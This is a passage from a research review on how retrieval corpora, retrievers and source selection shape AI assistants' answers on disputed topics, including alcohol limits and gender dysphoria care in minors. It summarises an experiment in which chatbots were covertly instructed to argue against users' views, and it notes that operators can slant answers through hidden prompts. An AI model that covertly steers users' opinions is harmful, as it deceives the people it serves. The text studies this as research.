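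The source's reputation made almost no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between a news site's reliability and how much a model's answer shifted, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was slightly higher, at 0.07. The results were similar when they told two of the models that the claim came from a retrieved snippet.

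When the researchers asked the models to rate the sites' reliability, the ratings agreed moderately well with published ones (0.41). But the models' answers mostly didn't reflect these ratings. Telling the models to rate the source before reconsidering helped somewhat. A model may therefore give a weak source nearly as much weight as a strong one even if a curator adds a warning label, so leaving the source out has a more certain effect.

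Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well. They were far more accurate about the mostly rich countries of the OECD than about other countries. Operators are most likely to build a special corpus for subjects that general models know poorly, where the model is also less likely to notice an error in a passage.

Researchers have found components inside models that promote either the retrieved passage or the memorised answer. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that these components can swap roles when the degree of conflict between passage and memory changes slightly. Adjusting one of them is therefore not a reliable way to control how much a model relies on its passages.

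### Wording and slant

The experiments on knowledge conflicts mostly use questions with one right answer. Many questions people ask an assistant don't have one, and for those the corpus may affect how the answer is framed more than it affects any single fact. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, using 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some articles promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, while others reflected accepted science.

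The researchers looked for pairs of words that often occur near each other. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of features that vary together, to identify three dimensions in the texts, each with two poles. One dimension, for example, had texts that endorsed hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs at one pole and texts about the pandemic's effects on mental health at the other. An expert in the method read the texts and wrote these descriptions.

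Salari and colleagues wrote two questions on each of 18 topics and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 7B version of Qwen2.5, with and without retrieved passages. Each model answered every question five times. The retriever could choose only from texts at one pole, and the researchers instructed the model to use nothing else. They then measured how similar the answers were to those texts, first by comparing embeddings and then vocabulary, with 1 as the maximum.

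For the texts that endorsed disputed drugs, average embedding similarity rose from 0.80 without passages to 0.87 with them. At the other five poles, it rose by 0 to 0.10, and the vocabulary measure changed by similar amounts. When a second set of instructions described the ideology and told the model to reflect it in its answer, adding passages raised embedding similarity by 0.05 to 0.13.

These changes are modest, and an answer can be similar to a passage without agreeing with it. An answer that explains why hydroxychloroquine doesn't work will share much of its vocabulary with an article that recommends the drug. A model restricted to certain passages will also pick up some of their wording, whatever their ideology. A better test would give the model the same question with passages from two opposing sides, but the poles in this study are not opposites in that sense. The paper's text is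 also inconsistent with its table about which differences under the ordinary instructions are statistically significant.

The paper's clearest example of a changed conclusion came from changing the instructions, with no passages retrieved for either answer. Under the ordinary instructions, Gemini answered that clinical trials had found no significant benefit from hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin. Under the instructions to reflect the ideology, it described the combination as potentially effective. An operator can therefore reverse an answer without changing the corpus, and a user who checks the sources would not find the cause.

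According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), AI browsers' news summaries are generally less slanted than the original articles. But when a neutral article got a slanted summary, the slant usually matched the outlet's. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. The subject also mattered, with neutral articles on immigration getting left-leaning summaries 10% of the time and right-leaning ones 2% of the time.

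Some of that may come from the models' training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented models. Only a few per cent of the documents took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88). This doesn't prove that the data caused the stances, but it suggests that a model has leanings to fall back on where the curator's documents offer no guidance.

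### Do readers' opinions follow?

No randomised experiment seems to have changed only an assistant's document collection and then measured its users' opinions. The closest is the second study in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), in which 223 participants researched a controversial topic with a chatbot and then wrote an essay. The chatbot's database held only neutral documents and documents on the participant's own side for some, neutral and opposing documents for others, and a balanced set for a further group.

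On a measure of how far they argued for the writer's earlier view, the essays averaged 52% with the agreeing chatbot, 35% with the balanced one and 16% with the opposing one. Opinions moved much less. People with the agreeing chatbot shifted 0.27 points towards the view they already held, while the balanced group showed no average shift, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The people with the agreeing chatbot also did not rate it as significantly more biased than the balanced group rated theirs, so users may find it hard to notice a slant that suits them.

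However, the researchers had also written prompts to slant the chatbot's answers, so the documents may account for little of this. The participants in the balanced group came from the researchers' first study, so people were randomly assigned to the agreeing or opposing chatbot, but not to the balanced one.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, kept the sources fixed and varied which facts an AI summary included. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of 12 search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

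People who saw a summary had attitudes about 0.4 points closer to its side on a six-point scale than people who saw none. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The difference appeared even though the same page also showed results for the other side. An assistant that gives only an answer doesn't show those results, so its effect could be larger. On the other hand, participants typically finished within five minutes, and the researchers measured their attitudes right after they had seen the page.

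*Search or Chat?* (2026) found that 66% of people who used a chatbot to learn about a debated topic kept the same attitude toward it. The pattern was similar for people who used a search engine.

The longest experiment found a very small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of them had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

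The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never encountered it. When someone asks an assistant with a specialised corpus, such as Magisterium AI, about women deacons, they have already raised the subject. Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation in another test, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The researchers note that biased sources could have larger effects, but in both tests they changed only the chatbot's instructions.

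An assistant can also move people towards the truth. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate political statements on a five-point scale and then showed them other people's responses. Some also saw a message from a bot that drew on articles from ten news outlets on the left, right and centre. Those who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.10 for those who didn't. But the researchers had told the bot which statements were true and did not test it with other outlets, so the balance of its sources may not have contributed to the result.

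## Does a balanced corpus give a balanced answer?

An operator worried about a slanted corpus can add documents from the other side. This produces balanced answers only if the retriever selects a balanced set of passages and the model uses them evenly. Recent experiments have found problems at both steps, though several of the effects are small.

### Three articles, one answer

In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models balanced articles directly instead of using a retriever. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, uses sets of three news articles on the same story, one each from the left, centre and right. The sets come from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of American news outlets. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each set, and the researchers kept only the 1,907 sets in which each article alone was enough to answer the question.

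The benchmark measures informational bias, the slant that comes from which facts an article includes, stresses or leaves out. GPT-4o mini answered each question three times, using one article each time, and another model split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. Roughly 47,000 of these appeared on more than one side. An automatic detector marked about 5,200 of the rest as biased, meaning they might sway a reader.

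Five people per fact had judged a sample by hand. None saw bias in "Netanyahu is 70 years old", two saw it in "Mark Morgan expressed confidence", and all five saw it in "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies". The last example suggests that the label sometimes reflects loaded wording as well as the selection of facts.

Each model then received all three articles and wrote one answer, which the researchers scored in three ways:

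- **Coverage** is the share of the unbiased facts, from all three sides together, that the answer includes.
- **Bias density** is the number of biased facts in the answer divided by the number of all facts in it.
- **Selective bias** is the share of one side's biased facts that the answer repeats, with a separate figure for each side.

Suppose three articles yield 24 unbiased facts, two biased facts from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. A model writes an answer of 20 facts. It includes 12 of the unbiased ones, one of the left's biased facts and both of the right's. Then

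$$\text{coverage}=\frac{12}{24}=50\%,\qquad \text{bias density}=\frac{3}{20}=15\%$$

and selective bias is 50% for the left, 0% for the centre and 100% for the right. The real data also have very few biased facts per question, about one per side, so a single sentence can change selective bias a great deal.

| Model | Coverage | Bias density | Left's biased facts repeated | Centre's | Right's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
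| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The models repeated about half or more of each side's biased facts, so combining the three sides did not filter out the slant. But they repeated the unbiased facts at a similar rate, which looks more like indiscriminate copying than a preference for slanted material.

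The evidence that models favour one side is weak. All four models repeated more of the right's biased facts than the centre's, but the gaps were 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for each includes zero. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers from three of the models on 100 questions, the gap changed direction for two of them. The researchers also always listed the articles in the order left, centre, right. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Llama and Gemma models rely more on the first passages when the passages differ in political slant, so the order alone could produce a gap between the sides.

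People also disagree about what counts as biased. The annotators agreed moderately, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector marks a fact as biased if the fact scores at least 0.30, and lowering that cutoff to 0.25 would have added 1,731 facts, a third of the total. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

### Telling or training a model to be neutral

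Lai and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 2 and Qwen2, using 500 of the questions. One prompt described left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, and another asked only for neutrality. Both lowered bias density by one to three points. Coverage fell by one point for Llama 2, but by 9 and 11 points for Qwen2.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had a much larger effect. It cut bias density from 7.9% to 2.6% in Llama 2 and from 10.0% to 2.4% in Qwen2. It also cut coverage by 22 and 33 points respectively, leaving each model with little more than a fifth of the unbiased facts. Yet selective bias rose slightly for every side in both models, because DPO had removed mostly neutral facts and left the biased ones.

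Lai and colleagues conclude that these methods reduce bias mainly by shortening answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because an answer that gets shorter but keeps its biased facts has a higher bias density. They also attribute Llama 2's low density before any training to short answers, but its answers averaged 125 words, the longest average among the eight models whose answer lengths they report. Its density may have been low because biased facts made up a smaller share of a longer answer. Bias density is therefore a poor target for training, since a model can lower it by adding other material without removing any biased facts.

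Larger models did no better. Lai and colleagues compared small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with versions that had roughly ten times as many parameters. Coverage hardly changed, but selective bias rose by 3 to 12.5 points for all three sides in both families. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so some of the increases may be due to chance, but all six comparisons showed an increase. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and the newest dated from 2025, so current frontier models may behave differently.

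### One claim, repeated

PoliFrameQA gives each side one article. In most real collections, some views appear in many more passages than others, partly because newspapers reprint agency stories and websites copy one another.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of such copies. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings, products and the like. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models could not have learned the right answer in training, and neither version was meant to be more plausible. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability that a model chose that table's version.

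The models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Two differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that a news site's reliability made almost no difference. Their study compared news sites with each other, whereas Schuster and colleagues compared different kinds of source and used models that had not already given an answer.

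*Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) found that GPT-4 and two smaller models were more likely to cite documents labelled as written by humans, even when a language model had written them.

Schuster and colleagues then found that repeating a text influenced models far more than attributing it to a second source. When they showed a government agency's table once and a social media user's table twice, all 13 models now favoured the user's table. The second copy shifted the probability towards that table by 30 percentage points on average, although it came from the same user and added no evidence. The shift was 34 points when two different users each supplied a copy, but only 6 points when the table appeared once with both users named above it. In that last case, the models still favoured the government's table.

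Telling models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. Before training, that model favoured the government over social media by only 3 points, so one extra copy easily outweighed the source's label.

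Curators therefore need to do more than count the documents on each side. Suppose a collection has five articles for a policy and five against, but the five in favour all reprint one agency report. The copies have nearly the same embedding, so a question that matches one of them probably matches all five, and they can fill a top-5 list. Even if an opposing article replaces one of them, the model receives the same claim four times and the objection once.

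Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to find. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing repeated information without regard to its source. Two agencies that reached the same figure independently provide more evidence than one, and deleting either report hides that. The experiment with one table and two names suggests a compromise: the operator could store a shared claim once and list everyone who made it. Nobody seems to have tested this on ordinary articles. Schuster and colleagues used tables and made the models choose an answer without reasoning first. A model that can reason about where its passages came from might discount the copies.

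### How retrieval can unbalance a balanced collection

Even without duplicates, the retriever may pass on an uneven selection, partly because of how the question is worded. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. They had a model write pairs of questions on the same story and theme, one as a left-leaning person might ask it and one as a right-leaning person might. In one pair, the questions were whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality and whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

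All six retrievers tilted towards the asker's side. The researchers scored each top ten from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share of left-leaning articles from the share of right-leaning ones. The score differed by 0.02 to 0.05 between the two versions of a question. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the tilt amounts to about one such replacement in every four to nine questions. The retrievers also tilted this way on real questions from Reddit.

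Two people can consult the same balanced collection and receive slightly different selections, each closer to what that person already thinks. The effect is small, and some of it is reasonable, since a person who asks about job losses should get articles about job losses.

Tang and colleagues found a less defensible effect when they rewrote health questions with features of African American Language. The retrievers ranked the doctor's original answer lower. The rewriting software introduced some errors, which probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, but real questions showed a gap in the same direction. Translating the questions into mainstream English did not eliminate the gap.

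Document length also matters. Because retrievers favour short texts, a side that publishes brief statements can have an advantage over one that publishes long reports, even if both have the same number of documents. The effect on answers can be serious. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave a model the decoys that their retrievers had preferred, it scored 34% lower than with no documents. However, those retrievers were older, and splitting documents into passages of similar size should reduce the advantage of short texts.

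Language can further skew which passages are selected. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) searched Wikipedia in 13 languages and kept 50 passages for each question. A reranker, a second model that reorders the results, then chose the best five. Most of the five were in English or the language of the question, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another. The retriever, which runs before the reranker, may have the same tendency. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that its retriever often scored English documents higher than documents in the question's own language.

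Wang and colleagues estimate that better choices among the same 50 passages would have raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 49 to 64 out of 100. They got the 64 by generating a separate answer from each language's passages and keeping the one that scored best. Taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if all the languages are equally useful, so the true gain from better choices is probably smaller.

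Favouring sources in the user's language can make answers more accurate. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared passages with the same meaning and found that people who asked in languages other than English got more accurate answers from passages in their own language than from English ones. Favouring the user's language becomes a problem when the passages differ in meaning, because local-language sources may include coverage of a local dispute that English sources lack.

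### Retrieval widens the range of claims

Despite these problems, retrieval tends to make answers more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and events in 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 differently worded requests, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. If *p* is the share of all claims that falls into group *i*, their measure of diversity is

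$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the model's actual mix of claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, it scores 1.8.

Without retrieval, the models' diversity scores averaged about 940. Passages from web search raised the average by about 660, or 70%. But even the most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, and the top 40 Google results for each topic scored about 19% higher, at 3,110. Wright and colleagues consider this a minimum estimate of the gap.

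That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since few people read 40 web pages on a topic. Few people ask about it in 200 ways either, so the study measures the range that users encounter collectively, not what one person sees. The study also counts false claims towards diversity as much as true ones. Newer versions were more diverse in most of the model families, so the gap may have narrowed since. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

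Countries whose topics had more diverse search results gained more from retrieval, with a correlation of 0.73. The United States was among the countries that gained most, perhaps because Wright and colleagues ran their searches from there.

### Detecting and showing disagreement

If balanced sources don't reliably produce a balanced answer, an operator can check the answer itself. Common tests of faithfulness don't suit this check because they accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even if another contradicts it. In September 2025, for example, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (*ConflictScore*, 2026) asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it strongly recommended that everyone should. Some of the documents it had retrieved supported this, but others described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

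ConflictScore splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each claim against each document separately, labeling the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. In one of the researchers' examples, this is four out of six, or 0.67. The second score uses the share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim, so it distinguishes an even split from a single contradicting document among many. Lower is better on both scores, and a model can lower them by qualifying its claims. For example, "Most people should get vaccinated, with some medical exceptions" agrees with both groups of documents.

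On 2,293 test cases, the method recognised 90% of the conflicts and correctly identified 98% of the cases without one. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from contradictory documents. About half of the claims were in conflict, and prompts asking for balance barely helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell from 0.51 to 0.50, and the most detailed instructions made Qwen3 32B slightly worse.

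The scoring may be partly to blame. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the software may split this into two claims and count each as one-sided, although a reader would call the report balanced.

Giving the detected conflicts back to the model worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, four models answered from search results, received a list of the conflicts and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But the second answer was sometimes worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it. After receiving the list of conflicts, it changed its answer because, according to most of the documents, chewing was illegal too.

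An operator could also show the conflicts to users, who could read the documents on each side. But checking every claim against every document took nearly ten seconds per test case. The method also gives all documents equal weight, so a conspiracy website that contradicts a health agency creates the same conflict as a second health agency would. Liu and colleagues tried having a model judge the documents' trustworthiness first, which raised accuracy from 85.03% to 85.19%.

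## How does choosing sources settle disputed questions?

An operator who wants a balanced collection must first decide which views belong in it. On a disputed question, that decision can settle the assistant's answer before a user asks. Curators decide how much evidence a claim needs before they admit a document that makes it, and which country's or organisation's guidance counts. They decide how much space a minority view gets and whose vocabulary the labels and summaries use. They also leave out some considerations, sometimes without noticing. Official advice on alcohol involves all of these judgments, and because the advice is numerical, readers can see how much some of them change the answer.

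### How much alcohol is "low risk"?

*Canada's Guidance on Alcohol and Health*, published in 2023 by the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction, rates one or two drinks a week as low risk, three to six as moderate risk, and seven or more as increasingly high risk. The boundary between low and moderate risk corresponds to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000 of dying early because of alcohol, and the boundary between moderate and increasingly high risk corresponds to about 1 in 100.

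The UK Chief Medical Officers (2016) advise men and women who want to keep their risk low not to regularly drink more than 14 units a week. They expect people who drink that much to have at least a 1% lifetime risk of dying from an alcohol-related condition.

US dietary guidelines no longer give a daily limit for alcohol. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, which the health and agriculture departments issued in January 2026, tell people to "consume less alcohol for better overall health" and list groups who should avoid it completely, such as pregnant women. The previous limits were two drinks a day for men and one for women, as DiNapoli and Rumney reported for Reuters.

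A UK unit contains 8 grams of pure alcohol, a Canadian drink 13.45 and a US drink 14, so the limits are easier to compare in grams.

| Guidance | Weekly amount | Grams of alcohol | Lifetime risk at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, top of "low risk" | 2 drinks | 27 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Canada, top of "moderate risk" | 6 drinks | 81 | 1 in 100 |
| UK | 14 units | 112 | at least 1 in 100 |
| US until 2026, women | 7 drinks | 98 | not stated |
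| US until 2026, men | 14 drinks | 196 | not stated |
| US since 2026 | no number | – | not stated |

An assistant's answer to someone who drinks 100 grams of alcohol a week, or about ten small glasses of wine, depends on which guidelines it uses. An assistant using the UK document would put this person within the low-risk guideline. One using the Canadian document would count just over seven drinks and put the same person in the highest risk zone. One using the new US guidelines could only advise drinking less, while one using the old US guidelines would have told a man that he was well within the limit and a woman that she was slightly over it.

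All of these answers are faithful to their sources, but each depends on how much risk a group of officials thought acceptable. If the assistant gives the limit without stating that level of risk, the user will mistake the officials' judgment for a medical fact.

The UK document makes the choice explicit by giving the 1% figure, and it leaves individuals to judge what risk they are willing to accept. However, the limit is in a list of recommendations on one page and the 1% figure is in paragraph 18 on the next, so a system that splits documents into passages may retrieve the limit without the figure. Mixing documents from different countries can also cause errors, because the UK limit is 14 units a week and the former US limit for men was 14 drinks a week, which is 75% more alcohol.

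### One set of data, many possible limits

Ireland is revising its alcohol limits, which the HSE's *Weekly low-risk alcohol guidelines* set at 11 drinks a week for women and 17 for men, with 10 grams of alcohol in each drink. To help with this, the country's health standards authority, HIQA, modelled the risks in *Modelling Alcohol-Attributable Mortality Risks and Hospital Admission Rates in Ireland* (2026). It estimated how much a man can drink per day before reaching each of two levels of lifetime risk, and counted the harm in three ways. The ranges in brackets are 95% uncertainty intervals.

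| Harm counted | Grams a day at 1 in 1,000 | Grams a day at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age 75 | 5 (under 1 to 9) | 18 (10 to 23) |
| Deaths at any age | 6 (under 1 to 14) | 13 (1 to 20) |
| Years of life lost | 3 (under 1 to 7) | 11 (6 to 15) |

For the last row, HIQA used thresholds of 17.5 years lost per 1,000 and per 100 lifetimes, because people in Ireland who die from alcohol-related causes lose an average of 17.5 years of life. The same data support a weekly limit of about two small glasses of wine or one of twelve or thirteen, depending on the row and column. HIQA writes that selecting a threshold is "not a purely technical determination" and leaves the choice to the people who will write the guidelines.

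Other countries have chosen different risk thresholds. According to HIQA, Australia, France and the UK accept a lifetime risk of 1%, Denmark accepts between 1% and 2%, and an analysis of seven European countries recommended 0.1%. Canada's 2011 guidance accepted no added risk compared with not drinking, yet it allowed men 15 drinks a week and women 10, because researchers then believed that moderate drinking protected the heart enough to offset other harms.

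Attitudes to risk don't explain all of the differences. A US government study, *Report on Alcohol Intake and Health*, found that Americans reach a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 7 drinks, or 98 grams, a week. Canada's guidance puts the same risk at 27 grams a week. The estimates are closer for a risk of 1 in 100, at 126 grams (9 drinks) in the US study and 81 grams in Canada's guidance. Small risks are hard to measure, as HIQA's wide intervals also show. A curator who picks one country's document therefore also picks its statistical model and its tolerance for risk.

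Experts also disagree about whether drinking a little alcohol has any benefit. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have lower overall mortality than people who never drink. This is an association, and moderate drinkers may be healthier for other reasons. The *Alcohol Intake and Health Study* (George, Naimi and colleagues, 2026) instead added up the risks from individual conditions. It found no protective effect at low levels, and a 1 in 25 risk of death from alcohol at 14 drinks a week, the old American limit for men. A curator who admits only studies of overall mortality will end up with a more favourable picture of alcohol than one who admits only studies of specific diseases.

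The words used to describe a risk matter as much as the numbers. Canada puts a 1 in 100 risk at the top of its "moderate" zone, while the UK calls drinking up to roughly that level "low risk". When the UK limits came out, the statistician David Spiegelhalter told the Science Media Centre that watching an hour of television a day is more dangerous to long-term health than drinking at that level, but that an average driver's lifetime risk from car accidents is much lower. An assistant that repeats "low" or "moderate" adopts one side's comparison without telling the user what it is.

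The drinking limits leave out some kinds of harm and benefit. HIQA did not model harm to people other than the drinker, although expert panels in several countries have ranked it above harm to drinkers. Bray, Aldridge and Gebreselassie (2026), in *Informing low-risk drinking guidelines*, point out that no existing guideline formally includes drinkers' quality of life, and that critics call the guidelines paternalistic. Using a survey of about 17,000 American drinkers, they concluded that including quality of life would support limits equal to or lower than those in many guidelines. But their measure covers health-related quality of life, so it would miss much of the pleasure of a drink with friends. They also compared drinkers at one point in time, so their results may reflect people in good health drinking more often.

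Mehmet Oz, a senior US health official, gave that pleasure more weight. Food Politics' *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines V. The Alcohol Non-Recommendation* (2026) quotes him calling alcohol "a social lubricant that brings people together", though he also advised that it's best not to drink. The alcohol industry largely welcomed the new American advice, according to BeverageDaily's *US drinking guidelines revamped in dramatic shift* (2026), but the liver specialists of the AASLD (2026) objected to the loss of specific limits. An operator whose rule is to use the latest official guidance takes a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to.

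The same rule gives an unclear result in Canada. The centre that wrote the 2023 guidance worked with Health Canada, the federal health department. But *The increase in risk classification using Canada's Guidance on Alcohol and Health* notes that the department had not formally adopted the guidance as of early 2025. Whether the guidance counts as official depends on how the operator defines "official".

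### Medical treatment of gender dysphoria in minors

An assistant can list several countries' alcohol limits without upsetting many people, but medical treatment of gender dysphoria in minors is harder to cover because the organisations involved disagree about what doctors should do and how to describe it. Gender dysphoria is distress felt when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. The main treatments in dispute are puberty blockers, which pause puberty, and the hormones testosterone and oestrogen.

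The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), in *Standards of Care, Version 8* (2022), supports these treatments for adolescents who meet conditions including a thorough assessment, lasting gender incongruence, and enough maturity to consent. Blockers can start once puberty has begun. WPATH accepts that few studies have followed adolescents, but holds that the evidence so far shows benefits for carefully assessed patients. It also regards delay as harmful because puberty makes lasting changes to the body. The previous edition, from 2012, argued that withholding treatment "is not a neutral option for adolescents". The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline also supports treatment, while grading the evidence as low quality. A 2025 joint guideline from medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows treatment case by case.

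Several national reviews have reached more restrictive conclusions. The Cass Review, led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass for the English health service, reported in 2024. For the review, University of York researchers assessed 50 studies of puberty blockers and rated one as high quality, 25 as moderate and 24 as low. The Cass Review recommended blockers only within research, and "extreme caution" in giving hormones to 16- and 17-year-olds. It accepted that medical transition is right for some young people, but found no reliable way to tell in advance which ones. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare concluded in 2022 that, for minors as a group, the risks probably outweigh the benefits. The US Department of Health and Human Services went further in *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), arguing that the risks are disproportionate and that doctors should decline to offer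 these treatments to minors.

Suppose a parent asks whether a 14-year-old with gender dysphoria can take puberty blockers. With only WPATH's standards, a faithful assistant would answer that blockers may be appropriate after a thorough assessment. With only the Cass Review, it would answer that doctors should prescribe them only as part of a study. With only the American government's review, it would answer that the evidence does not justify the risks, and would probably suggest psychotherapy. Each answer would cite an authoritative-looking document, and the parent would have no reason to suspect that the other two documents existed.

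The wording of a question can affect which document the assistant finds. WPATH writes of "gender-affirming" care and "sex assigned at birth", while the American review uses "pediatric medical transition" and the Cass Review uses "birth-registered" sex. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers favour literal matches, so a parent who uses one side's phrase may be more likely to get that side's documents. An operator who standardises the terms in labels or summaries would reduce this effect, but would have to choose whose terms to use.

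The organisations agree more about the quality of the evidence than about what to do with it. Gordon Guyatt, who helped create the most widely used system for grading medical evidence, worked with colleagues at McMaster University on reviews that rated much of the evidence as low or very low certainty. In 2025 he and several of those colleagues called it unconscionable to forbid the treatment on that basis, since doctors and patients often have to decide on uncertain evidence. The American government's review cited similar ratings as a reason to withhold treatment. Limiting a corpus to the most rigorous evidence reviews would therefore help an assistant describe the uncertainty, but would not settle what it should recommend.

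### The costs of being wrong

Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether evidence alone can settle when to accept a claim. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it can't. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people need more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a machine is stamping belt buckles correctly.

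A simple formula captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, which means when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Two organisations can grade evidence alike and give opposite advice because they weigh possible mistakes differently. In a hypothetical example, two doctors have read the same studies, agree about them completely, and put the probability that a treatment does more good than harm at 50%. One thinks that giving a harmful treatment is four times as bad as withholding a helpful one, so she needs a probability above 80% and doesn't prescribe it. The other thinks that withholding a helpful treatment is four times as bad as giving a harmful one, so he needs a probability above only 20% and prescribes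 it.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to judgments scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis, such as which method to use and how to describe what they observe. She discussed experiments on rats and dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting borderline cases as cancer reduces the risk of missing a real danger but increases the risk of false alarms.

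A curator who admits only randomised trials keeps out many weak claims about benefits, but also early reports of rare side effects, which trials are usually too small to detect. Using such a rule means treating some errors as worse than others, even though the rule can look like a technical standard of quality.

### Could an assistant report probabilities or hedge?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it. They can leave others to decide what to do, since the same finding may inform many decisions with different stakes. HIQA comes close to this when it gives the amounts for two levels of risk, with intervals, and lets others set the limit.

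Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the claim that the probability is 70%, and so still has to decide when the evidence for that claim is good enough. For an assistant, the problem is more practical. Most of its documents contain recommendations and few contain probabilities, so it would have to invent the missing numbers or take them from whichever document has some. Even with probabilities, a parent would still have to decide how to weigh fertility against distress.

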